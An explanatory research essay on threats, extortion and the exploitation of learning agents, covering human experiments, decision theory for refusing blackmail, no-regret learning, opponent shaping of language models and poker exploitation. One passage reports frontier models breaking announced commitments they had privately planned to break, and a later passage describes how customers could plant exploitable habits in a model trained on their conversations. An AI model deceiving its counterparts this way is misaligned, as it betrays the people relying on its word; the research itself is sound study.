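Human extortioners don't always stop when their partners retaliate. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players kept extorting even though their partners often defected in return. They earned less than generous players until the experimenters added a €10 bonus. Refusal is also a weak deterrent when the other side can easily find someone else. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have their partner replaced. Those who used this position to extort earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for those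 who didn't, and their partners earned only 16.1.

Language models may start with some of the same habits as people. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) had models play this game against 240 established strategies. The models retaliated against defection and adapted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy. Retaliation would hurt an extortioner, but quick adaptation to reward could lead a model to give in sooner.

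### What explicit theories add

A designer can give an agent a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on rewards it has already received. The simplest is a model of reputation, which the agent uses to estimate how many future threats a refusal will prevent. Another is commitment, which removes the option of giving in. If the opponent doesn't know about the commitment or doesn't believe it, the opponent will make the threat anyway.

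Decision theories that evaluate policies go further. In the earlier example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the market. If the advertisements would cost Bob $500 and leaving would cost him $300, then once she has made the threat, giving in is $200 cheaper for him than facing the advertisements.

Now suppose Alice predicts what Bob's agent would do, and makes the threat only if she expects it to give in. If she is right with probability a, an agent that always gives in loses an average of $300 × a, and one that always refuses loses an average of $500 × (1 − a). Refusing is better if a is above 0.625. At 99% accuracy, refusing costs Bob $5 on average and giving in costs him $297. If Alice is only guessing (a = 0.5), refusing costs $250 and giving in costs $150.

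An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action will cause, so it gives in once the threat has arrived. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that an agent should instead ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer, both in its own action and in other people's predictions of it. In the paper's example, a driver will rescue a traveller dying in a desert only if the traveller promises to pay $1,000 in town. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A causal decision theorist would see no reason to pay after arriving, so cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves. A functional decision theorist would pay, so the driver gives them the ride.

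The same reasoning supports refusing a predictable blackmailer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that refuses to pay even after seeing that the blackmailer has released a virus, because refusing was the best policy to adopt beforehand. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment" and notes that it works better the more accurately the opponent can predict the agent.

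Training can produce some of this resistance without an explicit decision theory. If the reward covers many encounters with a threatener who learns from the agent's responses, refusing may get more reward than giving in, and the training algorithm can find that policy by trial and error. The theory adds a reason to refuse the first threat, before the agent has any experience of threats stopping.

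One difficulty is that *Functional Decision Theory* gives no satisfactory general account of how an agent should reason about its own procedure giving a different answer from the one it actually gives. A more practical objection is that two committed parties can fail to reach a deal. If a proposer will never offer more than 1 unit and a responder will never accept less than 5, both get nothing every time. Each could argue that the other should have predicted its firmness and given way, and the argument for refusing doesn't determine which of them should.

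D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, observed a similar breakdown in people. Attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, they ended cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues designed their surrogate goals for cases like these, where threats fail. If Bob's agent refuses and Alice burns $100 instead of buying advertisements, Bob loses nothing. But this only works if Alice believes the agent cares about the burned money.

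Language models may find it hard to make such commitments credible. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models announce their actions before taking them in six repeated games. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others as non-binding, and the resulting differences in earnings lasted all ten rounds. In the most deceptive conditions, more than 90% of the broken announcements were ones the model had privately planned to break. An announced policy of never giving in might therefore deter one model and have no effect on another.

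### How language models respond to threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested models on 101 written scenarios, such as a fraudulent company that will spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, while others gave in too easily. Even strong models often yielded to pointless threats as much as to harmful ones.

The researchers suspect pretraining is responsible. When a character in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread unless someone pays $100, the character probably has reason to think the victim would mind. A model that has learned to continue such stories may predict that the victim pays. This habit would make an agent easy to exploit, because anyone could invent a threat that takes almost no effort to carry out.

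These early trials don't show how often models give in by default, because Oesterheld and colleagues then rewrote the prompt. They wanted responses to vary and told the models to ignore pointless threats, since they were studying surrogate goals rather than how to respond rationally to threats.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the training examples, the model treated threats to burn money like ordinary threats and refused pointless ones. Fine-tuning worked much better than describing the desired behaviour in a prompt, so training can change how a model responds to threats it has not seen. But the model was imitating answers the researchers had selected, and its training did not include the consequences of refusing or giving in.

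Liu and colleagues' buyer learned from the results of its negotiations, some of them with sellers who insulted and threatened it. But its reward covered one negotiation at a time, so it could not learn that refusing a threat would lead to fewer threats in later negotiations. An experiment to test whether a model can learn this would have to reward it for its total over many encounters with a threatener who remembers earlier refusals and can stop making threats. Repeating the experiment with a threatener who never adjusts would show whether the model had learned when refusing helps or had just learned to refuse every time.

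## Opponents who exploit the way an agent learns

If an agent repeats whatever has brought it rewards, an opponent can reward a bad habit for a while and then exploit that habit. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much an opponent can gain this way from several kinds of learner, and which learners are safe from such exploitation.

### Regret and no-regret learning

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing its best single action against the opponent's same moves. If an agent earns 400 points over 1,000 rounds and its best single action would have earned 450, its regret is 50 points, or 0.05 a round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on, whatever the opponent does.

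Such a learner has to randomise. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that an opponent who can predict the learner's next action can give that action a payoff of 0 and the alternatives a payoff of 1. A standard method called exponential weights therefore plays each action with a probability that grows with the action's past payoffs. In one version, an action's weight doubles for every point it would have earned so far. If action A would have earned 3 points and B 1 point, their weights are 8 and 2, and the learner plays A 80% of the time.

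With k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has an expected regret of at most 2√(ln k / n) per round. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.017. The guarantee holds against any opponent, but regret only compares the learner with fixed actions, so a learner can have no regret even if it would have done better by switching actions at the right time.

### A seller who builds a habit

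Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, showed how a seller can exploit this gap. In one version of their example, a seller has one item to sell in each of 1,200 rounds. The buyer values the item at 25 cents in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter, and the seller can't tell which value applies in a given round. Fixed prices of 25 cents, 50 cents and $1 would each bring in $300.

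The seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $1. Buyers find out the price only after committing to buy. Each buyer is a mean-based learner, which almost always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Exponential weights is one such method.

| Buyer's value | Rounds | Free items | Items bought at $1 | Buyer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 600 | 300 | 100 | $0 |
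| 50 cents | 300 | 150 | 150 | $0 |
| $1 | 300 | 150 | 150 | $150 |

The 25-cent buyer gains $75 from the free items and then loses 75 cents on each item it pays for. After 100 of these, its total from buying has fallen to zero and it stops. The 50-cent buyer also gains $75, but loses only 50 cents at a time, so it keeps buying until the last round. The seller collects $400, a third more than any fixed price would bring.

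None of the buyers has any regret. The 25-cent and 50-cent buyers both ended with nothing, but they would have earned no more by always buying or never buying. Each could have kept $75 by stopping when the price rose.

The seller can take nearly everything the items are worth to the buyers ($600 here) by offering more possible bids and timing the free and expensive periods for each bid. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

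Braverman and colleagues argue that buyers should obviously stop buying once the price reaches $1 only if they know the seller's plan, since otherwise they can't tell whether a few expensive rounds are an anomaly or the new norm. They also cite a study of advertising auctions on Bing, in which most bidders behaved much as no-regret learners would.

A buyer that never bids more than its value is safe from this scheme, but the seller can still profit by lowering prices over time. Suppose a 50-cent bid always wins and costs 50 cents, while a 25-cent bid wins nothing for 400 rounds and then wins every time for 25 cents. The $1 buyer keeps bidding 50 cents to the end because the 25-cent bid's total payoff stays behind until then, and the seller makes $350.

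### Earning more than an open commitment would

The usual benchmark for manipulation is the Stackelberg value, the most a player (the leader) can earn by openly committing to a strategy and letting the other player best-respond. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a leader can earn almost this much against any no-regret learner by playing the same strategy every round. They also used a game like the one below to show that a leader can sometimes earn more. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's.

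| Leader's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the leader loses 2. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

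Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

1. In rounds 1 to 500, the learner settles on Left. By the end, Left has a total of 50, Right has 0, and Middle would have lost 500.
2. In rounds 501 to 550, Left loses 1 point a round, and its total falls to 0.
3. In rounds 551 to 1,000, the learner plays Right. Middle would now earn 1 point a round, but it starts from −450 and draws level only at the end. The leader earns 2 points a round, or 900 in total.

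The leader averages 0.9 a round instead of 0. The learner finishes with 0 points, and no single action played every round would have earned it more, so it has no regret. Learners that use exponential weights change actions more gradually, but this makes little difference over a long game.

### Why swap regret protects a learner

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It asks how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action with another wherever it played that action. If aₜ is the learner's action in round t and uₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in that round, then

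swap regret per round = max over f of (1/n) Σₜ [uₜ(f(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)],

where f assigns a replacement to each action. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner 450 more points, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round.

Against a learner whose swap regret shrinks to zero, a leader can't average much more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the leader's moves form some mixture of Top and Bottom. Since the learner has almost no swap regret, Right was close to the best reply to that mixture. The leader could therefore have committed to the mixture openly and drawn the same reply, so its average in those rounds can't be much above the Stackelberg value. The same is true of the rounds where the learner played Left or Middle, and therefore of the whole game.

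Blum and Mansour found a general way to build such a learner. It runs a separate no-regret learner for each action, which learns mainly from the rounds in which that action was likely. In the example, the learner for Right has almost no record of the 500 rounds of Top, so it quickly learns that Middle is better. By the bounds Hartline gives, the combined learner needs about k times as many rounds for the same guarantee when there are k actions.

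Deng and colleagues showed that ordinary no-regret learning is enough in two situations. The first is a constant-sum game such as two-player poker, where whatever the leader gains the learner loses, and a no-regret learner already secures its equilibrium payoff. The second is a game in which the learner has only two actions. Replacing one action with the other throughout means always playing a single action, which ordinary regret covers. The gain from exchanging the two actions is the sum of the gains from the two replacements. Bargaining usually meets neither condition, so a bargaining agent needs the stronger guarantee more than a poker player does.

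Even a small amount of remaining regret can let an opponent gain a lot. Hartline describes a game in which the leader gets a point if it plays Up and the learner plays Left. The learner gets slightly more, say 0.01 points, if it answers Up with Right, and all other payoffs are zero. The Stackelberg value is 0, but if the learner always plays Left and the leader plays Up half of the time, the leader earns 0.5 points a round while the learner gives up only 0.005. As with a one-cent money pump, the loss may be too small for the learner to correct quickly.

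### Hidden values and several learners

The seller's buyers had no swap regret either, because each chose only between buying and staying out, and with two actions the measures of regret agree. The seller still earned more than it could have with any fixed price, because it faced several kinds of buyer that it couldn't tell apart. Over the whole game, the 25-cent buyer paid an average of 25 cents an item and the other two paid 50 cents, which no single posted price could have achieved.

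Braverman and colleagues designed a buyer that resists exploitation by also comparing its results with what it would have earned by acting as if it valued the item less. The 50-cent buyer in the example would have kept $50 by copying the 25-cent buyer, which stopped two thirds of the way through. Against buyers that learn to avoid this kind of regret, the seller can earn no more in the long run than it would by charging the best fixed price.

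Games with private information or several stages therefore need a stronger condition than no swap regret. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 result that identifies this condition for a broad class of two-player games. They studied several learners facing one manipulator, such as competing sellers on a marketplace whose owner wants a share of their profits.

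In their example, two learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point for matching a third player's choice. The third player earns a point whenever the learners disagree. Both learners use the Blum–Mansour method and see the same history, so they choose 1 with the same probability p, but they randomise separately. They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

If the third player chooses by tossing a fair coin, chance runs of 0s or 1s move p away from one half, and the learners agree more often. If it alternates between 0 and 1, p stays near one half. The third player therefore earns more by alternating than by playing any fixed mixture, even though neither learner has swap regret.

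The effect may be small. The proof guarantees the manipulator a gain of only about 0.00001 points a round, though the true gain could be larger, and the learners still match about half of the time. Still, the example shows that separate guarantees for each learner don't imply a guarantee for the group.

Collina and colleagues also constructed algorithms that protect the learners jointly but must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They proved that no efficient algorithm can provide this protection in all games unless equilibria are much easier to compute than most theorists believe. So the known defence in this setting is an equilibrium solver inside the agent rather than learned resistance.

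### Shaping a language model

The manipulators described so far followed plans that researchers worked out by hand. An agent can also learn to manipulate, which is called opponent shaping. Earlier methods required knowledge of the opponent's learning rule or relied on network designs that language models don't use. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea to language models with an algorithm called ShapeLLM.

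Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The ordinary learner played 20 rounds of a game, updated its weights with PPO to increase its own reward, and played again. The shaper updated its weights only after five such games, using its total reward across all of them. That total therefore included the effect of its early moves on what the learner did later. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes but had no access to the learner's weights.

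The games were standard ones in which each player chooses between two moves. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Press and Dyson's, except that a lone defector got 4 points instead of 5. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, if only one player swerves, that player gets 1 point and the other gets 3, but if neither swerves, both lose 5. The table gives average points per round after training.

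| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up cooperating almost every time with a shaper that almost always defected. It would have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, as it learned to do against another ordinary learner. A fixed extortion strategy can't push its victim below that level, but a shaper can change its play as the victim learns. This shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating.

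In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, PPO also did not protect this model the way no-regret learning would have. A no-regret learner with two actions would average at least 1 in the long run in the prisoner's dilemma and at least 0 in matching pennies. In chicken, however, swerving was the learner's best reply, and the shaper got no more than the Stackelberg value of 3, which a driver who openly commits to going straight also earns.

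Shaping worked just as well on learners that started by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, though the least cooperative ones had to be encouraged for longer. To check whether the shaper's extra information explained its success, the researchers gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes in the current game. That learner gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies, and in chicken the outcome depended on the players' starting habits.

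Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, two players get 4 points each if both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer. Pairs of ordinary learners usually settled on hare and averaged 1.30 points, while a shaper and its learner each earned 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma where the shaper got 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3, the learner earned 2.86 a round, compared with 1.00 when it faced another ordinary learner.

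Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only this one small model, in games with two moves, where each move was a single token with no reasoning or conversation. They don't know whether larger models would be easier or harder to shape. They adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game because its results had varied widely between runs. In matching pennies, they also slowed the ordinary learner's updates tenfold, which may have made it easier to exploit. They tested each shaper only with the learner it had trained alongside, so the results don't show that a finished shaper could steer a new learner.

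### The cost of adapting to weak players

An agent that always plays the same equilibrium strategy can't be baited, but it wins less than it could from weak opponents. *AlphaExploitem* tests a poker agent that reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent and adjusts its play without changing its weights. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 big blinds a hand from weak players it had met in training and 1.16 from unfamiliar ones. With the record hidden, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52.

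None of the weak players in the tests adapted to what the agent did. One switched styles, but only on a fixed schedule of every 50 hands. The tests therefore don't show how the agent would do against someone who played badly on purpose to mislead it.

Kuhn poker shows when such a trap is profitable. Suppose the players show their cards after every hand. The agent moves first, and it calls with every queen if its opponent has bluffed with more than a third of its jacks so far, and folds every queen otherwise. The opponent bluffs with every jack for 180 hands, which costs it 30 chips on average, and then stops. Its overall bluffing rate stays above a third for the next 360 hands, so the agent keeps calling with queens and the opponent wins 60 chips. The opponent's net gain over the 540 hands is 30 chips, exactly what equilibrium play would have earned.

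That trap gains nothing, but the opponent can do better by keeping the tally close to a third. It bluffs with every jack when the agent is about to fold its queens and never bluffs when the agent is about to call. It then wins 1/6 of a chip a hand, three times the equilibrium amount. The agent is vulnerable because it switches predictably and all at once, whereas a no-regret learner would change its probability of calling gradually.

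Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, limit the damage by giving the agent a budget for how exploitable it may become. Their agent starts from an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it at intervals:

1. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation.
2. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the evidence puts it more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
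3. It solves a version of the game in which the opponent shows these weaknesses with some probability and otherwise plays freely.
4. It computes how much a best response could win from the resulting strategy, and adopts the strategy only if that amount is within the budget.

The last check doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its opponent. An opponent could mislead the agent into an unprofitable strategy, but couldn't make it on average do worse than equilibrium play by more than the budget.

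In Leduc poker, Li and Huang's agent stayed within its budget of 0.15 chips a hand. It gained 6.2 times as much from 24 scripted opponents as a more cautious rule that allowed exploitation only after proof of profit. A simpler method, which used the same evidence but mixed equilibrium play with an all-out counter-strategy, had an exploitability of 2.04. But the agent's caution comes from a solver and an exact best-response calculation, so it isn't learned resistance, and Li and Huang tested the method only in games small enough to solve.

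### Frozen agents and agents that keep learning

How an opponent can exploit an agent depends on whether the agent is still learning. If the agent's weights are frozen and it has no memory, an opponent can't use one session to change how it behaves in the next. The opponent can still search for a weakness, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo, and a frozen agent will repeat the same mistake every time.

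An agent that learns in context, such as the one in *AlphaExploitem*, can pick up a bad habit during a session. Clearing the session history from its context should remove the habit, though notes that carry over between sessions could preserve it.

Habits in the weights last longer. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the learner's score, 0.10 points a round, after training had ended, when it could no longer correct itself. If a developer trained a model on customer conversations, a few customers could plant a habit in every copy of the model.

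Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to bargain against a frozen seller, which could not shape its learning. The buyer would be easier to exploit if its owner kept training it on live deals. A seller could give good prices to buyers that made high opening offers and walk away from those that opened low. Since the buyer's reward covered one negotiation at a time, it would learn to open high, and the seller could then raise its prices. Garcia Segura and colleagues' models could not exchange offers or messages, so their experiments don't show whether this strategy would work.
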